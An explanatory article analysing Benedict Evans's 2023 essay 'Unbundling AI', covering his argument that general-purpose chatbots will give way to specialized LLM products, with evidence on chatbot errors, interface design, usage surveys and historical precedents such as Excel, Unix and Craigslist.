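# Benedict Evans's essay "Unbundling AI" on chatbots and specialized software

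## The essay, its author and its question

*Unbundling AI* is a short essay that the technology analyst Benedict Evans published in October 2023, ten months after the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT. It is about what people will do with large language models. A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations, which lets it answer questions and carry out written instructions. ChatGPT is a chatbot, a product in which the user types or speaks requests to such a model and receives replies. A chatbot accepts any request, and Evans doubts that most people will end up using LLMs in this form. The title refers to the alternative, unbundling, which in the technology business means taking one use out of a general product and building a separate, specialized product for it.

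Evans begins by leaving other people to argue about chips, the size of models, the cost of running them, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual work a person can. He is interested instead in products, and asks, "What do you do with a technology that promises it can do anything?"

### The author

Evans began his career as a sell-side equity analyst, writing research on companies for investors at an investment bank. He then worked in strategy and business development at the mobile operator Orange, the British broadcaster Channel 4 and NBC Universal, according to the Computer History Museum's profile, *Benedict Evans*. By November 2014, when Elmer-DeWitt (2014) recommended him to Fortune's readers in *Mobile is eating the world*, he was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, and wrote a weekly newsletter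 with 24,000 subscribers. Leslie, in *How To Think About AI and Jobs*, reports that the newsletter now has nearly 200,000 subscribers and that Evans is based in New York. In *What matters in tech?*, on his own site, Evans describes his job as mostly "trying to work out what questions to ask", and the 2023 essay likewise ends with questions.

Evans calls himself an independent analyst, but he has had ties to technology investors. He spent six years at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in young technology companies, then returned to London and joined another investor, Mosaic Ventures, which put the essay on its own site. Mosaic mentions both moves in the biographical note beneath *Unbundling AI* and adds that he is now independent. However, an undated Mosaic staff page lists him as a Venture Partner, a title that investment firms usually give to part-time or outside associates. Mosaic invests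 $1 million to $10 million at a time in companies raising their first rounds of funding, and it now describes AI in Europe as its sole focus, according to The Next Web's *Reid Hoffman joins Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner*.

The tie matters because the essay's thesis suits a firm like Mosaic, which will have far more young companies to invest in if the uses of LLMs split into many specialized products than if one chatbot absorbs them all. Evans disclosed the connection in December 2022, when he discussed the software company Qatalog in *ChatGPT and the Imagenet moment* and added that "my friends at Mosaic Ventures are investors". *Unbundling AI* recommends no startup. Evans also has interests that favor the opposite outcome, since the companies for which he has given presentations include Alphabet (Google's parent) and Amazon. These are incumbents, established companies with existing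 products and customers, and they would like to keep the new uses for themselves.

His general view of AI probably shapes the argument more than his investment ties do. In *Benedict Evans*, an interview with the site Farnam Street, he called AI the biggest thing since the iPhone, but "only the biggest thing since the iPhone". He describes this as a centrist position, since people on one side of him compare AI to electricity or the industrial revolution. His "base case" is a platform shift, a change in the kind of system everyone writes new software for, like the earlier move to smartphones. New products get built around it for ten or fifteen years, and then something else comes along. In a 2026 interview, Lenny's Newsletter's *A rational conversation on where AI is actually going*, he still rated AI as big as the internet or mobile "and only as big".

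Evans assumes this in the essay but does not show it. He reasons from what happened to earlier general-purpose tools, and those precedents are a guide only if LLMs are the same sort of thing. A reader who thinks AI is a bigger break than the smartphone can accept the history and still deny that it will repeat itself. Even a bigger change could arrive as specialized products, though, as electricity reached the home in lamps, irons and refrigerators. Evans has left the question open. In *AI Eats the World*, a conversation at his old firm, Evans and Torenberg (2025) discussed what would have to happen for AI to count as more transformative than the internet.

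### ChatGPT in October 2023

Evans was writing about ChatGPT, which was primarily a text box. The user typed a prompt, the text that a user or program gives to a model, and a reply appeared underneath. Paying subscribers could choose a stronger model, GPT-4, for a limited number of messages every few hours. In August 2023, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that "a blank page can be intimidating," and it began opening new conversations with a few sample prompts.

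OpenAI had spent the year adding tools around the text box, mostly for subscribers. In *ChatGPT plugins* (March 2023), OpenAI explained that a model needed them because, on its own, it could draw only on its training data and could only produce text. To offer a plug-in, a company such as Expedia or OpenTable provided an API, which lets one program use another, and described what its service could do. When a user switched the plug-in on, OpenAI inserted that description into the prompt. The model could then write a request to the company's service during a conversation and use the result in its reply. In May, OpenAI began opening more than 70 plug-ins to all subscribers, Digital Trends reported in *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023).

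OpenAI ran two further tools itself. Code Interpreter, which reached all subscribers in July, let the model write programs in Python and run them in a sealed environment without internet access. A user could upload a spreadsheet, ask for a chart and download it. In early user studies, OpenAI found the tool most useful for mathematics, data analysis and converting files between formats. The other tool was web browsing. OpenAI released it to subscribers in May and withdrew it on 3 July because it could give users the full text of a web page if they asked for it. On 27 September OpenAI began restoring it, saying that ChatGPT was no longer limited to data from before September 2021. Evans's demonstration early in the essay that ChatGPT could read the news therefore relied on a feature that had only just returned.

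Subscribers reached all of these features through menus. To browse the web or use a plug-in, they had to choose that mode from a list before typing, so the general-purpose text box already came with a few settings. ChatGPT did not carry memories from one conversation to the next (OpenAI began testing that in February 2024), and it had no shared document that the user and the model could both edit. It was also not yet an agent in the later sense of a model that carries out a task over many steps, using files, programs and websites, with little supervision. Several of the complaints in *Unbundling AI* are about ChatGPT as it was at the time, and one has to separate them from those that would apply to any chatbot.

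### From buttons to any tool

The first step of the argument comes from Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Early personal computers had a command line: the user controlled the machine by typing commands, and had to remember them. A graphical user interface (GUI) replaced the commands with visible buttons, menus and icons. Evans has Gates seeing the first GUIs in the late 1970s at Xerox PARC, the research centre where much of the idea took shape, and realizing that many more people would now be able to use a computer. (Gates gives a slightly later date. Gates, in *The Age of AI has Begun*, puts the demonstration in 1980. Nothing in the argument hangs on it.)

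Prakash (2023), in *Bill Gates says the 'age of A.I. has begun'*, reported that Gates considers the GUI and ChatGPT the two truly revolutionary technologies he has come across. Evans uses the same pair to show a limit of the GUI. Users don't have to learn commands, but they can only click on what is there, and "someone has to make the buttons", so a programmer must first foresee each task and build a tool for it. An LLM seems to remove that limit too, because one program could become whatever tool the user describes.

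Evans had seen a similar promise before with Amazon's voice assistant Alexa and its imitators, which arrived almost a decade before the essay. People could talk to them in ordinary sentences, but they mostly ended up as voice-activated speakers, clocks and light switches. Machine learning had become good enough to turn the sound of a question about a cricket match, for example, into words, and the words into a request that a computer could act on. It also turned the assistant's reply back into speech. In machine learning, programmers give the computer a great many examples and it works out the pattern, so nobody has to write out the rules. Evans had explained the year before that writing a series of logical tests to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs never really worked, whereas using a million sample pictures of each did.

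Machine learning had solved the input, but people still had to build the output by hand, one kind of answer at a time. Alexa could give a cricket score only because someone at Amazon had built a cricket scores module, and the same was true of assistants at Apple and Google. A user could ask anything, but the assistant could answer only "10 or 20 or 50 things".

LLMs appear to supply the missing half. A company trains a model on a very large sample of text, and the model learns the patterns from it, so staff don't have to write one for each possible question. Evans says an LLM can answer questions about what was in its training data. It can also take in material that was not there, such as web pages or a table of figures, and find the answer in it, which is why he is willing to call it "in some senses a reasoning engine". In his example, ChatGPT read some news sites and then answered a question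 about a British news story from the week he was writing.

The figures for Alexa are illustrative, and Evans offers no data on how people used the assistants. His diagnosis is still plausible, and it explains why a machine that understood speech so well turned out to be of so little use. His comparison with LLMs is a bit too neat. In October 2023 ChatGPT could write about restaurants unaided, but it could reach OpenTable's booking service only through a plug-in that OpenTable had built. A plug-in takes less work than a cricket module, because the developer describes the service once and the model matches requests to it. But someone still had to build the connection, so the old limit remained for actions, though it had largely gone for answers. Evans allows for this by using the word "theoretically" twice in the sentence where he writes that LLMs solve the problem.

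### Two problems and a "probably"

Evans argues that being able to ask anything and get an answer creates two new problems. The first, which he calls a science problem, is that the answer might be wrong, because a statistical model produces what is probable given its training, and what is probable may also be false. The second is a product problem, because even a correct answer may not be the right way for the user to get the thing done. He writes that this "might be the bigger problem." Later he returns to Alexa and gives a related second reason for its failure, which is that question and answer in ordinary language may be the wrong interface for many purposes, however good the answers are.

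More accurate models reduce the first of these two problems, but they do not obviously reduce the second, which Evans thinks would remain even if the user were talking to an AGI. Judging the essay therefore requires evidence about how people work with the models, and in what kind of product, not just evidence that the models have become much better since 2023.

Evans then discusses error and the difficulty of knowing what to type, which he compares to using the spreadsheet program Excel. He likens learning to prompt to learning the old command line, and suggests that specialized products will take over particular tasks, as they did from earlier general tools. He also considers the "thin wrapper", a product that adds little more than an interface to another company's model. He wonders how far model makers, the companies such as OpenAI and Google that train the leading general-purpose models,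 will expand up the stack, the layers of a computing product from chips and data centres at the bottom to applications at the top.

Evans makes these claims tentatively. The word "unbundled" occurs only once in the body of the essay, where he writes that it "might be better" to split some tasks off into tools of their own. His most definite forecast is that an all-purpose model, for many of its uses, "will probably be abstracted into single purpose UIs", meaning interfaces that each do one job. The forecast concerns only the interfaces and leaves open who will make them, which could be a startup, an incumbent or OpenAI itself. Evans also says he does not know that it is clear yet whether the market will come to hold many cheap models or a few very large ones that do most of the work themselves. He has since become firmer on some of this, but the earlier essay should not be read as equally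 confident. In *AI, tools and transformation*, Evans (2026) flatly rejects the idea that people will stop needing applications because they can ask a model to make whatever they want.

In his 2023 essay, Evans compares ChatGPT to the first personal computers, which were extremely useful to a few people and puzzling to most. Their makers ran advertisements suggesting that buyers use them to organize recipes or balance a cheque book. Evans grants that ChatGPT was already very useful for writing code and rough drafts, but says that to many other people it looked much like those early computers: "it can do anything, but what?"

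## Why Evans doubted the chatbot as a product

### Probable answers

An LLM builds a reply one small piece of text at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, adds one of the likelier ones to the text so far, and repeats. Unlike a database, it never looks up a record, so it can always produce a likely next word, even when asked about a name for which a database would have no entry and return nothing.

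Evans illustrates this with ChatGPT's attempts at his own biography. They gave him the right kind of university and the right kind of jobs, but a reader who wanted to know which university he went to would have to use Google. A novelist inventing a character could use the same text unchanged, since the details wouldn't need to be true. And if someone asked Evans for a long account of his life, he could correct ChatGPT's draft faster than he could write his own.

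An error matters only if the question has a wrong answer, and it matters less if the user can easily spot it. In *Are better models better?*, Evans used this in early 2025 to explain why LLMs had caught on first in software and marketing, because programmers can test code and advertising copy often has no wrong answer.

Evans asked ChatGPT, then running the model GPT-4o, how many elevator operators worked in the United States in 1980. The census figure is 21,982. ChatGPT gave a wrong number with no source. When he pointed it to the census, it gave a different wrong number and a link to the correct document. He uploaded the document and then explained where to look in it, but still got wrong numbers. Evans was most bothered that he could not have known they were wrong without doing all the work himself.

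Letting a model search the web removes one cause of error, because the fact no longer has to be in the training data, but the model still has to choose a good source and copy the figure correctly. Evans's *The Deep Research problem* (February 2025) describes both steps going wrong in a sample report that OpenAI had put on its product page for Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds. The report said that 69% of Japanese smartphones were iPhones and 31% ran Google's Android. One of its two sources had not shown 69% for over a year. The other repeated a research firm's figures, which were nearly the reverse, at 63% Android and 36% iPhone. A Japanese regulator's survey found a split of about 53% Android and 47% iPhone.

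Evans argues that if a table contains mistakes, he has to check every number in it, so a model that improves from 85% right to 91% right saves him no checking. That seems correct at those rates, but it cannot be true at every level of accuracy. People rely on reference books that contain occasional mistakes, and Evans himself allows that a model that was right 99.99% of the time might be good enough. At some level of accuracy below 100%, checking is no longer worth the effort, and that level depends on the task.

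Evans's two cases don't establish an error rate. They are one question and one row of a table, and by 2026 One Useful Thing's *Claude Dispatch and the Power of Interfaces* described GPT-4o as obsolete. Nobody can infer from them how well a model of late 2026 would answer a question about elevator operators. His point that wrong answers are hard to tell from right ones has held up better. In a 2026 essay in the newsletter Wisdom of Crowds, a writer who uses AI for journalistic research reports that no amount of prompting gets rid of invented facts and that telling a model to check its own work is a placebo. The writer recommends connecting the model to something that can test its output, such as a compiler, which turns code into a working application and rejects malformed code. This is one user's experience, but it matches Evans's rule about where errors are easy to find.

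### One reply in place of ten links

Evans also treats error as a matter of design, and asks, "how do you present and package uncertainty?" Google traditionally answered a search with ten links, so users understood that the answer was probably in one of them. A chatbot returns a few paragraphs that read like the answer. In his view, footnotes and a warning at the end don't really fix this, because readers are used to taking well-made sentences as a sign that the writer knows the subject, and an LLM produces them whether or not the content is right.

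His best example came in 2024. Evans, in *Building AI products*, had just spent an hour on India's online visa application, so he knew what it involved, and he asked ChatGPT about it. Most of the points in the reply were partly or completely wrong. He calls the test unfair, since it demanded precise facts from a system that produces probable ones. But nothing on the screen told him that this was a bad question, and a traveller who had not yet filled in the form would have had no reason to doubt the reply. He also cites a Deloitte survey which suggests that people are more likely to be misled by this apparent certainty once they have used such systems. (That could mean that use breeds trust. It could also mean that trusting people are the ones who take up chatbots.)

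A chatbot can express uncertainty. When Evans asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, the elevator question, it gave no number and warned that it would probably make one up. He considered this a real strength, since a model that is bad at judging whether a particular answer is wrong may still be good at recognizing the kinds of questions it tends to get wrong.

Many people use chatbots for what Evans advised against. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 86% of chatbot users said they search for information with chatbots, the most common of the nine uses in the survey, and 42% said they get medical advice from them (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The designer Budd (2026), in *What Designers Should Take From Benedict Evans’ Latest AI Deck*, agrees with Evans that chat is unlikely to be the final interface for most work, but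 now often goes to ChatGPT or Claude before Google, especially for a synthesis rather than a set of links. People evidently value a single fluent answer highly, even at some risk of error. The survey cannot show whether they judge that risk well.

### What to type

Even if a chatbot's answers were all correct, the user would still face an empty text box. Evans compares it to an empty spreadsheet, which could also become almost anything, but says the chatbot gives its user even less to go on. He grants that part of the problem is unfamiliarity and that part of his objection may be "legacy thinking", since people first force a new tool into their old ways of working and only later change how they work to suit it.

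The empty box is only part of the difficulty. Google's home page is an empty box too, but people can use it without lessons because they know what sort of thing to type. A chatbot's box accepts a search, a legal question, or a request for a poem or a computer program, and it looks the same whether the model is good or bad at the task. Budd sees an advantage in using one box for everything, because there is no new interface to learn. The Pew figure on searching suggests that most people cope by treating the chatbot as a better Google. Evans predicted this in 2023 and thought it would keep them from finding out what else the chatbot could do.

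Evans has since focused his argument more on the user than on the chatbot's text box. In 2026 he wrote that most people are not tool builders, and that a very good divorce lawyer spends the day thinking about clients and cases, not about what better legal software would do. The writer Jasmine Sun made much the same point in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog. She wrote that if you tell a friend they can now create any app, they will say it sounds great, fail to think of one and forget about it. Programmers learn to notice when a repeated chore could be a script, but other people mostly don't. If this is right, sample prompts won't help much, because they can only remind people of tasks they already recognize as jobs for a computer.

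### Working on something

Evans also complains that users could not directly edit what ChatGPT produced. A spreadsheet, a photograph in Photoshop or a page in a text editor stays on the screen while the user works on it, so the user can see how far it has got and change any part. ChatGPT in 2023 returned a finished reply. To change its third paragraph, the user had to describe the change, press a button and see what happened. "You don't work on something that evolves under your hands," he writes, and he compares the process to Battleship, in which players call out squares and wait to hear whether they have hit anything. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) makes a related criticism, that chatbots give users only an illusion of control.

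One Useful Thing describes an experiment in which a small group of finance professionals carried out a complex valuation with GPT-4o. The researchers used the transcripts to estimate how much mental effort each turn of the conversation demanded. The model made people more productive, but they seemed to lose some of the gain coping with its replies, which were very long and kept offering new topics. Once a conversation became disorganized, it stayed that way, because the model followed the user's structure and the user was too overwhelmed to impose a better one. These difficulties were worst for the least experienced people.

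One Useful Thing blames the chat interface, but the experiment it describes does not quite establish this, because it measured strain only within chat. A test of the interface would also need people to do the same valuation with the same model through something other than chat. Shorter replies might have removed much of the strain without changing the interface. One Useful Thing doubts that much has changed, because newer models still produce walls of text. The disorganization is harder to explain without blaming the interface, and it fits Evans's complaint well, because a conversation only grows longer and people cannot delete the parts that went wrong as they could in a document.

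The products have changed considerably since 2023. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, lists OpenAI's additions to ChatGPT, including tools that create and edit files, so a user can turn research into a document or build a presentation. Agents go further by working on files the user already has. One Useful Thing's author messaged Claude from a phone, asking it to check whether a graph in a slide presentation was out of date. Claude opened the presentation on the author's desktop computer and searched the computer for newer data. When given a link to a more recent paper, it cut out the new graph and put it into the slide.

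This answers half of the complaint, because the result is now an ordinary presentation that its owner can keep and edit by hand. The waiting has, if anything, got worse. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can work for hours on its own, and someone who described the job wrongly may find out only at the end.

Agents make up for the wait by doing much of the trial and error themselves. A coding agent can run a program, read the error message, change the code and run it again, and the user never sees the failed attempts. This works well when the computer can check whether an attempt worked, as it often can with code. It helps much less with a sales pitch or a floor plan, where only the user can judge the result and would probably want to see it early and adjust it often. Evans's 2023 suggestion that working by question and answer might suit some tasks and not others has held up better than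 the Battleship comparison.

### Commands, pens and AGI

By autumn 2023, there was plenty of advice on writing prompts. For instance, telling the model to imagine it was an ambitious vice president at an advertising agency might help when asking it for slogans. Evans objects that "if you need a manual, it's not 'natural language' anymore". Serious ChatGPT users were memorizing "obscure incantations" and keeping files of prompts that had worked, much as an earlier generation had memorized typed commands. He concludes that ChatGPT moves beyond the GUI but also returns to the kind of interface the GUI replaced.

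The comparison is fair about memory but less fair about failure. A command line rejects a misspelled command, while an LLM can handle bad spelling and vague wording and nearly always returns something. That makes an LLM far easier to start using, but a poor prompt produces a weaker answer instead of an error message, so the user may never learn that a better answer was available.

If prompting felt like using a command line, many people would probably say they couldn't do it. Among Americans who don't use chatbots, 29% told Pew that not knowing how was a major reason. It ranked fourth of five reasons, behind lack of interest (60%), worries about personal data (54%) and distrust of the answers (45%). Among those who do use chatbots, only 16% lack confidence in their ability to use them, though people can be confident and still get much less out of a chatbot than they might.

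The command line has meanwhile come back among people who like it. One Useful Thing remarks that the coding agents, the most complete of the specialized AI tools, look like something from a 1980s computer lab. ChatGPT, by contrast, has acquired buttons. In *Interfaces in the Age of AI*, the interface designer Birman lists its separate areas for chat, work and code, plus sidebars, libraries, modes and switches, and calls the result "a complete mess". Evans expected somebody to turn prompts into buttons, and in this case OpenAI did it inside its general product.

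Evans's boldest claim is that the objection to chat would hold even for an AGI, and he supports it with the history of pen computing. People write with pens, so for decades technology companies assumed that a pen was the natural way to control a computer and would catch on once the hardware was good enough. Evans considers the pen on Apple's iPad technically flawless, but hardly anyone answers email with it. Designers call it skeuomorphism when a new thing copies the form of an old one for no good reason. Talking to computers because we talk to people might be the same mistake.

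The iPad shows that an interface can feel natural, work perfectly and still not be what people want, but it doesn't show that this is true of conversation. The pen lost to the keyboard, which does the same job faster, whereas it is hard to name anything faster than conversation for a request like "find me a cheaper flight on Thursday". The claim has better support in two habits people have with capable humans, which a more intelligent machine would not change. Architects and their clients can talk perfectly well, but they still point at a drawing. Birman adds that even people with servants chose what to delegate and what to do themselves, partly for the pleasure and the sense of control.

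Models may come to design the interface themselves, however. One Useful Thing reports that Claude can now produce interactive charts in the middle of a conversation, and expects models to generate whatever interface is needed. Saxton (2026), in *The Anything App*, similarly thinks that people will usually start with a conversation, with graphical interfaces generated on demand behind it. If they are right, Evans is correct that text is not enough, but nobody has to build the buttons in advance. deadneurons, in *Chat is Going to Eat the World*, expects a single assistant to become the interface to every shop and service, but admits that completing a booking still means going back to the browser. These forecasts also face the problem of the lawyer who never thinks about software, because a model can only generate an interface for a task that somebody has thought to bring to it.

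### How often people use chatbots

If the chatbot is the wrong product for most people, we would expect them to use it little. Evans argued in *How will OpenAI compete?* in February 2026 that they did, describing usage as "a mile wide but an inch deep". ChatGPT had 800 to 900 million weekly users, but only about 5% of users paid, and 80% had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025.

Evans correctly says that a thousand messages a year is just under three a day. He then describes these users as turning to ChatGPT a couple of times a week at most, which does not follow, because someone who sent two messages every day would have sent 730 in a year. If the figure includes people who joined in the autumn, it further understates how often they used ChatGPT. The figure does show that most users were not heavy users, but many could still have used it daily.

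The number of users has kept growing. In July 2026, OpenAI announced more than 1 billion active users, according to CTV News, and on 2 November OpenAI's Adam Fry put the figure at 1.2 billion a week, according to Sacra. Evans had already objected to such numbers in *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, where he recalled that weekly and monthly counts proved worthless for judging social media, because an app that somebody opens once a week isn't really working for them. He estimated then that 5% to 15% of people found a use for chatbots every day, and that at least twice as many found one only once a week.

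In February 2026, 49% of US adults said they used chatbots: 24% daily, 10% several times a week and 15% less often. About half of users were therefore daily users. Daily use was about one in three among adults under 50 and 7% among those aged 65 and over, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026). These figures are self-reported and cover all chatbots, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's counts. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that most people who try a chatbot can't think what to do with it.

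Evans has suggested that light use might be "a time problem", with habits forming slowly while the models mature, or a product problem. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* lends some support to the first explanation. In a 0.1% sample of users who signed up between October 2025 and May 2026, people were sending 50% more messages a day six months after joining and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. The task count is weak evidence, since the number of things a person has ever tried can only go up. The rise in messages is better evidence, provided that OpenAI also counted the people who gave up. Otherwise, the average could have risen because the least interested users left.

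The models also improved during those months, so the same growth might be due to better answers. Evans doubts that light users need a better model, because someone who has no use for ChatGPT this week may have no use for a smarter version either. Pew found that distrust of the answers keeps some people away, but lack of interest keeps away more, and about two-thirds of non-users say they are unlikely to start within a year. People may lack interest because they see only an empty box and nobody has shown them a use for it, or because they have considered using a chatbot and decided against it.

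If the interface is the problem, people should use the same models much more when they reach them another way. At OpenAI, they apparently do. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026) reports that the company's agent Codex accounts for 99.8% of the text its models produce for its own staff each week. But an agent that runs for hours produces far more text than anyone could read in a chat, and few workplaces have so many programmers. Search is a more ordinary comparison. In a Pew survey, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, compared with the 49% who use chatbots. Those readers did not have to think of anything new to ask, but they did not have to choose the summary either, because the search engine shows it automatically.

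## How general tools turn into specialized ones

The AI summary above search results comes from a model that the search company has applied to one specific task. Evans expects many uses of LLMs to take this form, because people have moved tasks from general tools to specialized products before.

### Invoices in Excel

A small business can track its invoices in Excel using VLOOKUP, a function that finds an entry in a table, and nested IF formulas that, for example, mark a bill as overdue. Evans grants that this works. But billing recurs every month, and after a while the owner wants things a spreadsheet doesn't provide, such as automatic reminders to late payers or a form that an assistant can't break. Eventually these needs become so specific to billing that somebody can build and sell a separate product for them. For invoices, that product is QuickBooks, an accounting program for small firms.

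When a user opens a new file, Excel offers templates, which are ready-made spreadsheets for particular jobs. Each is a candidate for specialized software, and Evans writes that every one of them "is a company". Microsoft presumably offers templates only for jobs that many people do, so the list is a rough guide to demand.

The venture capitalist Tunguz says firms tend to switch from spreadsheets to specialized software when they reach medium size, as their teams specialize, more people need to work on the same information, and managers want more control over it. By the time a startup calls, the buyer has been struggling with the spreadsheet every day and needs little persuading. He adds that customers have already learned from Excel what software can do for them, because people who began with a quick sum went on to build lists, charts and small programs. Pew found that looking things up is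 the most common use of chatbots. If that remains true, people may learn less from them about what software can do.

### Unix and Craigslist

Alongside the Excel templates, Evans cites an older remark that every Unix function became a company. Unix is an operating system that people traditionally controlled with typed commands, each doing one small job. Evans had already called the remark "an old joke" in *New Productivity* in 2019. Rickard, in *Every Unix Command Becomes a Startup*, credits it to the investor Chris Dixon in 2014, but the idea goes back at least to 2007, when Marc Hedlund advised entrepreneurs to find an old Unix command that nobody had yet put on the web. The blog kottke.org reprints his list in *Startup idea generator*. In that list, the commands find and grep, which search a user's files, became Google, and the mail program pine became Gmail.

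The Unix examples fit this pattern less closely than the Excel ones. Hardly anyone can have given up grep for Google, since grep searches files the user already has and Google searches other people's pages. Instead, someone took the idea behind a command and rebuilt it for people who would never have typed one. Hedlund offered the list of commands as a source of business ideas, and it is a good one, but it is weaker evidence that general tools lose their users.

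Startups have built specialized businesses around sections of Craigslist, a website for classified ads of every kind. In January 2010 Andrew Parker, of the investment firm Spark Capital, published a picture titled "Spawn of Craigslist", which showed the site's home page with the startups that were going after each section. Airbnb and HomeAway were going after vacation rentals, and Etsy after arts and crafts. Evans cited the picture in *Unbundling* in 2013, when he thought LinkedIn was "especially vulnerable" to the same kind of competition. In 2019 he wrote that every Craigslist section, LinkedIn category or Excel template becomes a company. His employer at the time, a16z (2019), went further and argued that broad platforms eventually break "in all but a few circumstances".

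Craigslist had a network effect, meaning that it became more valuable to each user as more people used it. Pixel Envy's *'Leaving Twitter'* quotes Evans as saying that building a better Craigslist was pretty easy, but that none of the attempts really worked because the network effects were too strong. Founders instead took one use at a time to get around Craigslist's hold on buyers and sellers. QuickBooks, by contrast, took invoices from Excel because invoices needed different controls. Evans calls both "unbundling", but only the Excel kind has much to do with his complaint about chatbots, which concerns the fit between a tool and a task.

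### Saved prompts and early PCs

In 2023 the equivalent of the spreadsheet full of formulas was ChatGPT with a few plug-ins and a text file of prompts that had worked. A specialized product hides the prompt, so the user fills in a form or presses a button and the program sends the finished text to the model through an API. If prompts are a return to the command line, as Evans thinks, these products replace the commands with buttons. He thought that hundreds and perhaps thousands of companies had already produced first drafts of such products that year.

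Digital Native's *The ChatGPT Prompts That Can Be $1B+ Companies* describes how two prompts could become an app. The first, which circulated on TikTok, told ChatGPT to ask ten questions one at a time and then write out the user's goals for 2025. The second turned those goals into a daily schedule. The hypothetical app, Dream Life, would put each question on its own screen, produce the schedule without further instructions, and send reminders through the day. The reminders are probably the best part of the idea, since a file of saved prompts does nothing until somebody opens it. The author, who invests in startups, is keen on the prospects but expects most such apps to have no users.

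Evans ends his essay by comparing ChatGPT to the first PCs instead of to Excel, and the change matters more than he suggests. QuickBooks replaces Excel for a particular task, whereas a program written for a PC runs on the PC and makes it more valuable. VisiCalc, the spreadsheet that came before Excel, was so useful that people bought computers just to run it, as Every's *The Great AI Unbundling* (2024) recalls. So if ChatGPT resembles Excel, specialized products will replace it for its best uses, but if it resembles an early PC, it still needs those products to make it more valuable. Both could be true, because the chatbot is separate from the model underneath it. People could stop using the chatbot for a task and switch to a product whose maker still pays to use the model.

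### Three kinds of product and the electric motor

By 2024 Evans had a more careful scheme that divided products into three kinds. The first is a chatbot that accepts any request. The second keeps to a narrow domain, so its screens can show users what it can do and what to ask. His example is an internal tool at the advertising group WPP that lets staff steer a model toward a brand's tone of voice or a particular audience. Its users would not think to ask it about an unrelated subject such as appendicitis. In the third kind, the user sees neither prompt nor output and may not know that the product contains an LLM, because the model only makes some feature work better or cost less to build. Companies absorbed most of the previous wave of machine learning this way.

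The 2023 essay mainly describes narrow tools. Including hidden features as well makes Evans's position easier to defend, since a company can put a model inside software that people already use without persuading anyone to adopt a new product. But it also stretches the term "unbundling" a long way, because a feature that Microsoft adds to Word has not left a general product to become a separate one.

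Evans admits that it seems paradoxical to take a technology that can do anything and sell it in single-purpose pieces. He answers by comparing it to the electric motor, another general-purpose technology, which people buy as part of a drill, a washing machine or a blender rather than in a box of motors from a hardware store.

The design critic Donald Norman used the comparison in his 1998 book *The Invisible Computer*. According to McClellan (1998), in *Designs on a PC-free future*, households in the 1920s bought a motor by itself, along with attachments for mixing food or sewing. Motors later disappeared into separate appliances, and Norman expected computers to do the same. In *What's Wrong with the PC?*, Norman (1998) likened the PC to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things but none of them particularly well. He predicted simple devices for single jobs, such as a wall display for weather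 and traffic. Norman has since judged that he was right about people wanting weather and traffic information, but they got it on smartphones. The home shopping list also moved to the smartphone, so one general device replaced several of the specialized ones he had predicted.

Evans answers that PCs and smartphones did replace typewriters, calculators, voice recorders and music players, but each of those jobs still has its own software, and "most people don't use Excel as a word processor". Specialization moved from the device to the program. That seems right as history, but it makes the motor comparison a weak basis for prediction. Norman concluded from it that there would be many kinds of computer, while Evans, a quarter of a century later, concluded that there would be many kinds of program on the same computer. Someone could accept the comparison and still expect one program with many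 kinds of conversation. Evans himself allows for this when he says that LLMs might move up through all the levels "to the top", though he did not think they could do so yet.

### Failures, survivors and tasks that move back

Lists of companies that unbundled something leave out the attempts that failed. Parker's picture is a partial exception because he revisited it four years later. He said in Business Insider's *Here's Proof Every Startup Idea You've Ever Had Craigslist Already Does* that some of the startups had gone public and others were out of business. Roughly six to eight of the 34 had turned into billion-dollar outcomes. Parker rightly calls that a superb result for an investor, but it is weak support for the claim that every section becomes a company. He also hadn't found a startup for some of the sections.

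The auction site eBay has a similar record. Grinda recalls in *Thoughts on building successful vertical marketplaces* that specialist sites once seemed likely to take eBay's business category by category. Many, such as those for expensive guitars or audio equipment, did well for a time and then faded, while a few, such as StubHub, lasted. Tunguz wanted to draw a picture like Parker's for Excel but found that no list of Excel's uses existed, so nobody can work out a success rate there.

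Excel is still widely used after four decades in which companies have turned many of its uses into separate products. *Microsoft Excel celebrates 40 years as a mainstay for SMEs* (Williams, 2025) gives estimates of 750 million to 1.2 billion monthly users. TechRadar considers Excel less dominant than it once was, but the rival it names is Google Sheets, another general spreadsheet. Evans never predicted the end of Excel or ChatGPT, so this doesn't refute him. But it does show that a general tool can lose many tasks to specialized products and still be more widely used than any of them. Even a thorough unbundling would therefore not make the chatbot a mistake.

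Tasks also move from specialized software back to general tools. Evans likes to tell of a consultant who said that half of his jobs were moving people from Excel to a database and the other half were moving them back. The even split is a joke, but Evans gives a reason for moving back in *New Productivity*. If a task is peculiar to one company and central to its business, a product made for the whole industry may fit badly, and the company goes back to making its own. He adds that startups that replace a spreadsheet often produce a flexible canvas of their own, find that it confuses normal people, and add templates. Other startups then turn those templates into separate products. "The unbundler gets unbundled, or rebundled," he writes. The 2023 essay mentions the consultant but bases its argument only on the moves from Excel to a database, which support its case.

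### Asking the model for the tool

In all of these precedents, the general tool couldn't create the specialized one, but an LLM may be able to. A business that outgrew keeping its invoices in Excel had to buy a program such as QuickBooks, because writing its own took skilled people a long time. A model can now write a program on request, or do the billing itself without one. People may go on repeating tasks and wanting controls that suit them, as Evans describes, without needing to buy specialized software.

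Evans has stated the case for a general tool as well as its supporters have, and the design agency Big Medium quotes him at length on it. He says someone with a parking ticket to dispute or taxes to file could simply ask the model for help. It would find the right websites, ask the user the right questions, read a photo of a mortgage statement and fill in the forms.

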